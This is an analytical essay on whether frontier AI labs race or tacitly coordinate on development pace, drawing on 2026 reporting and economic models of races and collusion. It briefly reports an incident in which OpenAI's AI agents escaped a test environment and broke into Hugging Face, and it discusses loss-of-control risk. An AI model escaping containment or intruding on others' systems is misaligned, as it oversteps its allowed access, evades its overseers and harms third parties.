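# Competition or tacit coordination: what drives the pace of frontier AI development

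## The two explanations and what each predicts

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest. It is less clear which other companies count, though the chief scientists of Meta AI and of Thinking Machines, a start-up, both signed a July 2026 statement by employees of "frontier AI companies".

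Frontier AI labs compete for the same customers, and they all build fast. Observers explain the speed in two main ways. One is that each lab hurries because its rivals do. The other is that the labs share interests that matter more to them than their rivalry, and they act on those interests together, with or without an agreement. The two explanations predict different responses to a limit that binds every lab. Labs caught in a race might welcome it, whereas labs with a common interest in expansion would fight it.

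### Research pace and release pace

Pace can mean research pace, which is how fast capability grows inside the labs, or release pace, which is how often new models reach the public. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Five days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Judging by releases alone would have understated OpenAI's research progress.

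Pacing is the labs' 2026 term for deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it means taking enough time to align and safeguard the models, not halting training. A late launch is poor evidence of pacing, because a lab can hold back a finished model while its researchers continue at full speed. A lab can also launch early to win customers without having sped up its research.

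### Racing

A lab is racing if it goes faster than it otherwise would because a rival might get ahead. In the strongest version of the argument, arriving first brings customers, investors and influence that arriving second does not. A lab that slows down alone gives up some of these advantages and removes only part of the danger, because its rivals keep going. Every lab can work this out and knows that the others can too, so they all go fast, including those whose leaders would prefer that everyone slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

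Many people inside the labs give the racing explanation themselves. More than a thousand employees wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, in comments collected in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that competition by default rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk. These statements are good evidence that insiders believe the racing explanation but weaker evidence that it is right, because people who build something they consider dangerous have a motive to think that their rivals leave them no choice.

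The words "than one otherwise would" also imply a comparison with a world nobody has observed. Gan (2026), an economist, makes the comparison exact in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to research. In the racing case, arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the no-contest case, the labs still choose separately, but the prize is awarded at random, regardless of when they arrive. Under a common rule, every lab devotes the same share to research, set at the level that maximises their joint payoff. The effect of racing is the difference in speed between the racing and no-contest cases, and any speed that remains without the contest has some other source.

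### Coordination on restraint and on growth

Tacit coordination means rivals act in their joint interest without an agreement, because each expects the others to do the same. An explicit agreement is a commitment that rivals communicate to each other, in private or in public. The coordinated pause that Anthropic raised in June 2026 would need an explicit agreement, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid it.

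Frontier AI development has features that favour tacit coordination. There are few labs, they can watch each other's launches, and they will face the same rivals next year, so a lab that stops coordinating can expect the others to respond. But the labs might coordinate on two quite different things.

One explanation is that rivals restrain themselves, holding their pace below what competition would produce. The labs have reason to want this because keeping level with one another is expensive. In Gan's model, each lab also gains when the others go slower, because a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all of them. Subscribers to the labs' chatbots allege something similar in a September 2026 lawsuit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the four companies of agreeing that progress should be "slower than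 competition would otherwise produce".

Rivals may also coordinate on growth, jointly supporting fast expansion and resisting outside limits on it while they still compete for customers. *Artificial Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025) makes the strongest case for this. It argues that the few firms that own the computing power and the data benefit from the belief that bigger models are better. It also argues that the industry uses talk of an arms race with China to avert regulatory scrutiny, and presents regulation as an enemy of innovation. The labs could do all this without an explicit agreement, because a new rule that would burden every lab gives each its own reason to oppose it. This also weakens the argument, since each lab may have independently sought a policy that benefits them all.

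Evidence for restraint can be evidence against growth, and vice versa. If the four labs all let their research slow for three months with no outside cause, that would support restraint and count against the view that they are jointly pushing for speed. If they instead combined to defeat a law that would have slowed them all, that would support growth, since labs that were quietly holding each other back might have welcomed the law. A writer who calls both "coordination" can treat either event as evidence for it.

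People can also read the same event both ways. After the heads of the four labs endorsed slower development in September 2026, the plaintiffs called it an illegal restraint, while the former Trump official David Sacks suspected regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Some policies would fit both descriptions. For example, a limit that slowed newcomers much more than the leaders would both slow development and protect the leaders' position.

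### Explanations that need neither

A common cause speeds up all the labs at once, whatever their rivals do. Cheaper computing is one candidate. Another is AI that helps with research. Amodei attributes the faster progress since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and describes this as starting to happen across the industry. Financial pressure may be a third. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026), by a supporter of the employees' statement, blames the speed of the two leading companies on market competition and on the need to pay off debts and justify valuations. Competition is part of the racing explanation, but debts would push a lab to move quickly even if it had no rivals.

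Each lab may also simply want the technology early. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Profit is another reason to want it early. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which he called AI a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year. The size of the prize doesn't prove that labs are racing, though people often cite it as proof, because a monopolist would want the money too. The prize leads labs to race only if those that arrive early get more of it than those that arrive late.

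Gan's no-contest case shows how labs can move fast even when none is trying to beat another. Each lab values money more the sooner it arrives, and it counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds for everyone. The labs therefore go faster than they would under a common rule.

### What to look for

The explanations differ most in the reaction function, which is how one lab's choice of speed depends on what its rivals do. That choice depends on rivals under racing or coordination on restraint, but hardly at all if a common cause or the lab's own wish sets the pace. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main one, and the last column marks observations that several explanations predict.

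| Evidence | Racing | Coordination on restraint | Coordination on growth | Common cause | Own wish to build early | Shared by several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Launches bunch; one lab's launch brings others forward | Launches slip together; finished models wait | Frequent launches, in no special order | Launches bunch after new chips or tools arrive | Each lab launches when it is ready | Bunching: racing, common cause |
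| Hiring | Labs outbid each other for researchers | Labs avoid poaching; pay stays flat | All labs expand, and still poach | All labs hire more when money is easy | Each lab hires heavily, whatever rivals do | Fast hiring: all except restraint |
| Lobbying | Each lab seeks limits that also bind its rivals | Labs jointly back limits on speed | Labs jointly oppose limits and seek support for expansion | No particular pattern | Each lab opposes limits on its own account | Support for common limits: racing, restraint. Opposition: growth, own wish |
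| Public statements | "We would slow down if the others did" | The same words, followed by a slower pace | Warnings that limits would hand the lead to others | Credit to computing power and better tools | Emphasis on benefits and urgency | Conditional offers to slow: racing, restraint |
| Response when one rival slows | Others keep going, ease off in part, or speed up | Others slow to match, and speed up again if it does | Others keep going | Others keep going | Others keep going | Keeping going: all except restraint |

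The columns overlap in every row, most of all in hiring. Rapid recruitment at rising pay fits four of the five columns, so on its own it is little more than evidence against restraint. Statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence until conduct matches them.

The last row is the most useful, but it needs careful reading because racing labs may also slow down when a rival does. In Gan's illustrative calculation, when one of three labs cuts its research from half its computing power to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. When the first lab makes a smaller cut, its rivals slow a little if the prize is large relative to the rest of what a lab stands to keep, and speed up if it is small. A partial slowdown by rivals is therefore consistent with racing. Under tacit coordination, rivals would match the slowdown fully and speed up again as soon as one lab defected.

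In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. A slowdown by rivals in those weeks would be weak evidence for either explanation, because Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Rivals may have been reacting to the break-in rather than to OpenAI's pause.

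Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture. This test would not distinguish between the two explanations either, because a lab racing its competitors would also refuse to slow down alone, which is what the employees complained of in their statement.

### Why parallel conduct settles little

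Parallel conduct is similar behaviour by rivals. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road raise their prices by the same amount on the same morning. The owners may have talked, one may have seen the other's sign and followed, or the wholesale price may have gone up overnight and both passed it on. *Price fixing*, a guide for businesses from the US Federal Trade Commission, tells a customer who asks about such a rise that it could come from an agreement or from independent responses to the same market conditions.

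More observations of the same sort do not remove the difficulty, which Manski (2006) calls the reflection problem in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. Someone who knows nothing of optics and sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell whether one moves the other or something else moves both, however long they watch. They need outside knowledge of how the two are connected.

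Researchers sometimes have enough data to tell coordination from a common cause. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) examined about 1.6 million daily petrol prices in Perth, Australia, from 2001 to the start of 2015. Before April 2009, large price increases came on various days of the week. Afterwards, nearly all of them came on Thursdays, and from March 2010 the daily cuts between increases settled at two cents a litre. The average retail margin rose from 4.85 to 10.01 cents. The parallel prices alone would not have shown coordination, but Byrne and de Roos also had daily wholesale prices, so they could subtract the obvious common cause. They could also compare Perth with other Australian cities, where margins rose less, and track BP, the largest retailer, as it led price changes and ran small pricing experiments to test whether its rivals would follow.

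Much of this is missing for frontier AI. Outsiders rarely know when a model was ready, so they cannot tell a rushed launch from one planned for months. There are also far fewer launches to study than petrol prices, and there is no second frontier industry, unaffected by the same chips, investors and discoveries, to serve as a comparison as the other Australian cities did. When several labs launch within weeks of each other, the dates alone are compatible with a race, a common cause or even a deal.

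### Racing in research, coordination in politics

Each of the two main explanations may account for part of the labs' behaviour. Economists call it semicollusion when firms cooperate on one matter while competing on another. For example, two labs could bid against each other for a researcher and also sign the same letter opposing a state law.

Observers most often suspect coordination in lobbying. Axios quoted the New York legislator Alex Bores, who argued that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. One company's lobbying cannot show coordination unless the others lobbied for the same outcome, and not only for their own separate reasons.

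If labs worked together against outside limits while competing in research, both could speed up development. Success in keeping limits away would leave each lab free to race harder. Even conclusive proof that labs coordinated their lobbying would not show whether they were racing in research.

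## Formal models of an AI race

Economists modelled races between firms, usually for patents, decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention, and the first to find it takes most of the reward. The AI models keep this structure and add a danger to everyone.

### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race in which several identical firms each make one investment in research. A larger investment gives a firm a higher chance of discovery each month, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. As more firms join, each invests less because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it.

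The firms in this model also invest more than would maximise their combined profit. A firm that spends more gains partly by improving its chance of taking a prize that another firm would otherwise have won, and it doesn't count the other firm's loss. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the level best for society and make research too fast.

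In Loury's model, a firm's chance of discovery does not grow with experience, so no firm can get ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets that chance grow, and assumes that the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both kept going to the end. A tiny head start then decides the outcome. The leader will reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile before the follower does. The follower foresees that it will have to quit later, so it quits at once, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

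A firm that is behind stays in the race because it hopes to become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues found two ways this could happen. Research may come in stages, so the trailing firm can still finish a stage first, or firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In both cases, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and once one is far enough ahead, the others drop out.

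*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) made research progress depend partly on chance. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

Frontier AI resembles the cases in which these models predict intense competition, because several labs are close together and keep their best AI systems private for a time. But the models also make it harder to tell whether a lab is racing by watching how it responds to its rivals. A lab that ignores them may have a secure lead, and the models predict that a racing lab with a secure lead would ignore its rivals. The predictions about quitting apply less well to frontier AI, because they assume that the winner takes nearly everything, and a lab in third place can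 still sell to customers.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which hurrying risks disaster, whereas in a patent race it only costs money. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

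A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the winner, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

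*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions and five teams run a 60 percent risk.

The risk is higher when teams have information about capabilities. When every team knows every capability, the leader can take full precautions if its margin over the runner-up is wide, but must skimp on them to stay ahead if the margin is narrow. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take greater risks. For two teams with *μ* and enmity *e* both equal to 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent in either case. When *e* is one half, it rises from zero to 42 percent if all capabilities are public and to 56 percent if each team knows only its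 own.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, the winner of a race with more teams is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

AI labs publish test scores and launch products, so they are closer to the public case, in which teams know each other's capabilities, though some of the labs' capabilities remain hidden in unreleased models. In that case, as in the patent races, competition is most intense between near equals. The model is less useful for explaining pace, because it contains no dates and assigns each team's capability at random. It also takes enmity, or how much each team minds another winning, as given, but whether the labs mind who wins is part of what distinguishes a race from other explanations of their speed.

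### Gan's model of the labs' choice

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If development proceeds at full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations.

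Each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the lab divides the rest between customers and capability research. The lab chooses only the share for capability research, which it holds constant. Progress at any given level of capability rises with the square root of the computing power that the lab puts into research. A lab that does less research also reaches each stage later, when it has more computing power. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

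In Gan's model, danger comes partly from using a capable model and partly from training a stronger one. It grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the standard rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing down allows more time for this research but also prolongs exposure to existing models. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay "the value of a month" and measures it in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. A cumulative hazard of *H* implies a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*).

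If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps its basic business value, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times that value. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are tied.

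Under a common rule, all three labs finish at the same time, and one of them wins the prize however long they delay. The only cost of another month's delay is getting the money later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent. The labs therefore keep slowing down until one more month would reduce the hazard by less than that.

A lab deciding alone loses more by waiting. With each month's delay it loses the 0.25 percent plus about 2.5 percent from lower odds of winning the prize, or about 2.75 percent in total. Its own delay also removes only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three labs would. It will therefore wait another month only if a month's delay by all three would remove at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, of the hazard. Without the contest for the prize, the threshold would be three times 0.25 percent, or 0.75 percent.

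For *N* labs, the racing threshold is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and *π* is the prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake. The table gives the resulting research shares, durations and risks.

| Case | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
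| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded at random | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule leaves out consumers and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so sixty-nine months is how long the labs would take if they coordinated on restraint purely for their own benefit. The figure also depends heavily on the growth of computing power. With computing power doubling every six months, each lab would have nearly 3,000 times as much by the end, so it could finish while devoting less than a thousandth of that power to research.

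### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing carries a 75 percent risk, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. The gap arises because labs compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. The share of the gap that Gan attributes to competition depends on which of these two factors is removed first.

If the prize no longer depends on speed, the risk falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab instead first counts all the danger it creates, while the contest continues, research falls to 3.1 percent of computing power and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two effects multiply because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of the prize.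 Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

These shares fall when the assumed danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when counted first and 20 percent when counted second, for an average of 44 percent. The labs' disregard of the danger to one another then accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest.

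Each lab races harder when there are more labs, as the table shows. Gan gets this result by assuming that, if all labs move at the same speed, the industry's total danger doesn't depend on how many labs there are, so an extra lab adds competition but no danger of its own. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as labs enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

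Open publication has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so a lab would bear the full danger of what it added. Both reasons for going too fast would disappear, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, a lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and some research stays private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also read the findings.

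Risk falls much less when one lab slows down alone than when a rule binds all three. If one lab slows to the share a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction they would achieve if all three slowed.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies committed to safety controls and audits but to no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could reduce the risk if they led labs to do more safety research. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall only to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule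 with the same safety share.

### What the model can show about real labs

None of this is evidence that the labs are racing. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then calculates how strongly a head start must affect the odds of winning the prize to produce that share. Both that share and the 18 months are inputs. The model shows what a contest of that strength would do and what would change without it.

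If labs faced a 75 percent risk and understood it, impatience for the money and disregard of the danger to rivals would together justify a threshold of only 0.75 percent a month. Half their computing power implies 8.3 percent, so something else must explain the difference. Gan attributes all of it to the contest. But a founder's wish to see diseases cured early, or a belief that the danger is exaggerated, would also raise the threshold, and either would appear in this calculation as a stronger contest.

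The belief about danger matters most. If the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no contest of any strength fits the 50 percent share, because the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. Just above that level, the contest explains very little. When the contest is removed first, it accounts for 35 percent of the gap at an assumed risk of 15 percent and 58 percent at 20 percent.

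Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the model needs a higher figure than these general estimates because it covers only a takeoff at full speed. That is a fair point about the true risk, but a lab's behaviour depends on the risk its leaders perceive. If they put it at 10 percent, the model would explain their speed without any race.

The fit also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous, and moving through that level quickly avoids more danger. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put half their computing power into research does better by either slowing almost to a halt or going as fast as it can. If the contest keeps its baseline strength, labs facing a takeoff of nine or twelve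 months still race, devoting the maximum 95 percent of their computing power to research.

The pace of development in the model depends heavily on the strength of the contest. At half the baseline strength, racing labs put 8 percent of their computing power into research and take 29.4 months, whereas at twice the baseline they put in 95 percent and take 14.6 months. Researchers could test the model by using customers' behaviour to estimate how much a month's lead is worth to a lab. They would also have to add customer revenue, which Gan leaves out of the labs' payoffs, so a lab in the model loses no income when it moves computing power from customers to research.

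### Does a shared danger slow anyone down?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental work. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to favour speed over safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Gan reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that each lab brings its own computing power.

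Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner and can also make it more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm has more to spend on safety.

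*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. In Gan's model, the risk does not cancel out, because each lab's speed adds to the total danger, so a lab that slows down makes itself a little safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

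These results conflict because the models differ on whether a lab can reduce the danger by holding back. If a rival would soon build the same system just as carelessly, holding back achieves nothing, so the risk does not affect the lab's decision. If each lab's training runs add further danger, a lab concerned about that danger has a selfish reason to slow down. A leader who warns of catastrophe and still builds at full speed may therefore be consistent and sincere if they expect rivals to go ahead regardless.

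The models also disagree about how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can be better off. In Gan's model, rivals may instead speed up when a firm cuts back slightly.

### When to release a finished model

The models above all concern research or deployment on the way to a decisive technology. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", instead models when a lab should launch a product. Two firms develop similar AI models, whose quality improves at a diminishing rate, and the first to release gets more than half of the market. A firm without a rival would wait until the gain from further improvement no longer exceeded the cost of delaying income. With a rival, each firm has a reason to launch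 slightly before the other, so the launch moves earlier until going first is worth no more than waiting and taking the smaller share.

Under Qi's formula, a rival can make a firm release its model much earlier and at much lower quality. Suppose that a model closes 63 percent of the remaining gap to its maximum quality each year, that income loses 10 percent of its value for each year it is delayed, and that the first firm to release takes 60 percent of the market. A firm on its own would then release after about 29 months, at 91 percent of maximum quality, while a firm facing a rival would release in under nine months, at 51 percent.

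Qi also finds that a minimum quality standard can delay the launch to the socially best date. A compulsory wait between announcing a model and releasing it makes the outcome worse, because firms announce earlier to keep their place in the queue. This second result depends on the assumption that work on a model stops at the announcement. Qi also assumes that better models are always safer, whereas in Gan's model the danger grows with capability.

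Qi's derivation of a prediction that release dates will cluster, which would be useful for judging the labs' actual launches, is unsound. In the main result, both firms release at the same early date and split the market equally. At that date, though, releasing first with the larger share is worth exactly as much as waiting. Releasing together with only half the market is therefore worth less than waiting, so one of the firms would do better to wait. In Qi's worked example, the second firm does wait, until the date it would have chosen without a rival. With the numbers above, the two launches would be about 20 months apart.

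## Economic theory of coordination without agreement

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its speed once, so no lab can reward a rival for holding back or punish one that doesn't. Real labs face the same rivals year after year. Economists have studied this kind of repeated competition, mostly to explain how sellers keep prices high without talking to one another. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the theory. It uses the usual economic term for tacit coordination, "tacit collusion".

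### When fear of retaliation is enough

Suppose that each firm earns a profit of *C* per period while all of them hold back. A firm that stops holding back earns a larger profit, *D*, for one period. Its rivals then retaliate, usually by returning to ordinary competition, and from then on it earns only *P*, which is less than *C*. Firms value later profits less than current ones, at a rate given by the discount factor *δ*. At *δ* = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

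Holding back forever is worth *C* + *δC* + *δ*²*C* + …, which adds up to *C* / (1 − *δ*). Breaking ranks is worth *D* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) shows that a firm will hold back if *C* is at least (1 − *δ*)*D* + *δP*, or

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from breaking ranks. The bottom is that gain plus the loss in every later period.

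In the standard example, *N* firms sell the same product at the same cost. While they keep the price high, each earns 1/*N* of the total profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which everyone sells at cost and earns no profit. The condition then becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. The threshold rises because, with more firms, each has a smaller share of the profit and so gains more by undercutting.

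These thresholds are low. A discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25 percent per period, or 25 percent a month if rivals can retaliate within a month, and nearly any firm is more patient than that. But meeting them only means that firms could sustain a high price. Ordinary competition is always an equilibrium too, meaning that no firm gains by departing from it alone, and Ivaldi and colleagues stress that theory cannot predict which outcome firms will settle on.

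The other firms must also be willing to retaliate. AI labs easily meet this condition, since the natural response to a rival that speeds up is to speed up as well.

### How frontier labs compare

Four labs would need a discount factor of 0.75 in the price example. They would also have to settle on what restraint means without discussing it, which is harder in a larger group. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, found that the mergers the European Commission expected to lead to tacit collusion were largely confined to markets with two firms of similar size. In a separate article, Davies contrasts these with prosecuted cartels, which had six members on average, often of very different sizes. The contrast suggests that larger groups need to communicate to collude, but neither sample is representative, because merger decisions reflect what officials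 believed and prosecutions cover only the cartels they caught.

Rivals must also be able to detect when one of them undercuts the high price. George Stigler stressed this problem in 1964, and Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled it in 1984. In a simplified version that Ivaldi and colleagues present, two firms see only their own prices and sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had vanished, its rival could cheat without being punished. The firms therefore need a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, even if neither cheated, and they return to the high price once the war has lasted long enough to make cheating unprofitable. With a discount factor of 0.9, a two-period war is enough if demand vanishes one time in ten. If it vanishes four times in ten, the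 war must last eight periods, and above 44 percent no war is long enough to deter cheating.

A lab that sees a rival pull ahead may not be able to tell whether the rival put more computing power into research or its researchers had a good idea. Hidden internal models, like the one OpenAI revealed in September 2026, make this harder. Labs that were tacitly restraining each other might therefore alternate between quiet spells and bursts of racing, some of them unprovoked. An outsider who saw only a burst would wrongly conclude that there was no coordination.

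It can be unclear what breaches a tacit understanding, even when it concerns price, which is a single number. Ivaldi and colleagues ask, for example, whether a Christmas promotion would breach a tacit understanding not to cut prices. Labs coordinating on the pace of development would have to decide whether a breach includes releasing a cheaper version of an old model or running a large experiment that leads to no product.

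Firms can coordinate more easily when they interact often, because they can retaliate sooner. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers, since large, rare orders are more tempting to win and delay any punishment. Labs change their products often, but a decision to build a large data centre or start a major training run is more like a bulk order.

Barriers to entry protect the future profits that make restraint worthwhile. If newcomers force the price down to cost in half of all periods, two established firms need a discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.5 to sustain restraint, the same as if a third firm had joined permanently. The cost of frontier training keeps most newcomers out, but not the Chinese companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that gives its model away has little to lose from a price war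 over access to models, so the US labs have little to threaten it with. In September 2026, Axios quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejecting a pause for a similar reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. In an illustration with two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, while a mutual pause of the same length reduces it to 27 percent. But after 12 months the follower would overtake the leader, whereas a mutual pause could continue.

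Market growth favours restraint because it makes future profits larger relative to today's. If demand grows by half every period, the minimum discount factor (the weight firms place on next period's profits) at which two firms can sustain restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.33. But growth also attracts new firms, which can cancel this effect.

### Breakthroughs and lasting leads

Innovation makes coordination much harder to sustain. The greater the yearly chance that an outsider's breakthrough drives all the existing firms out of the market, the less those firms care about the future, because they may not be in it. If there are four firms, each with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, and retaliation takes a year, restraint fails once that chance exceeds about 17 percent. That threshold is not high for an industry where AI increasingly helps to build the next AI.

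A lab may also gain a lead that later punishment can't undo. Suppose it earns 10 per period while everyone holds back and 16 in the period when it secretly speeds up. If retaliation then cuts its profit to 4, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter it. If its lead lets it keep earning 10 despite retaliation, the threshold rises to 1. If it can earn 12, even a perfectly patient lab would speed up.

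Ivaldi and colleagues report that firms cannot collude on factory capacity if demand is constant and plants never wear out, because once a firm builds extra capacity, its rivals can only adapt. When demand grows or plants wear out, rivals get another chance to retaliate. AI models become outdated quickly, so rivals can usually erode an ordinary lead. But if a lead in AI itself speeds up research, the leader might pull further ahead while its rivals are still responding.

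Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion on research is "very unlikely", because rivals cannot easily monitor each other's research and its results are uncertain and slow to arrive. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI labs are tacitly holding back. But Ivaldi and colleagues were considering ordinary industries, where firms hold back only to earn more. AI labs may also hold back because they fear a disaster that would ruin all of them.

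### Restraint when racing is dangerous

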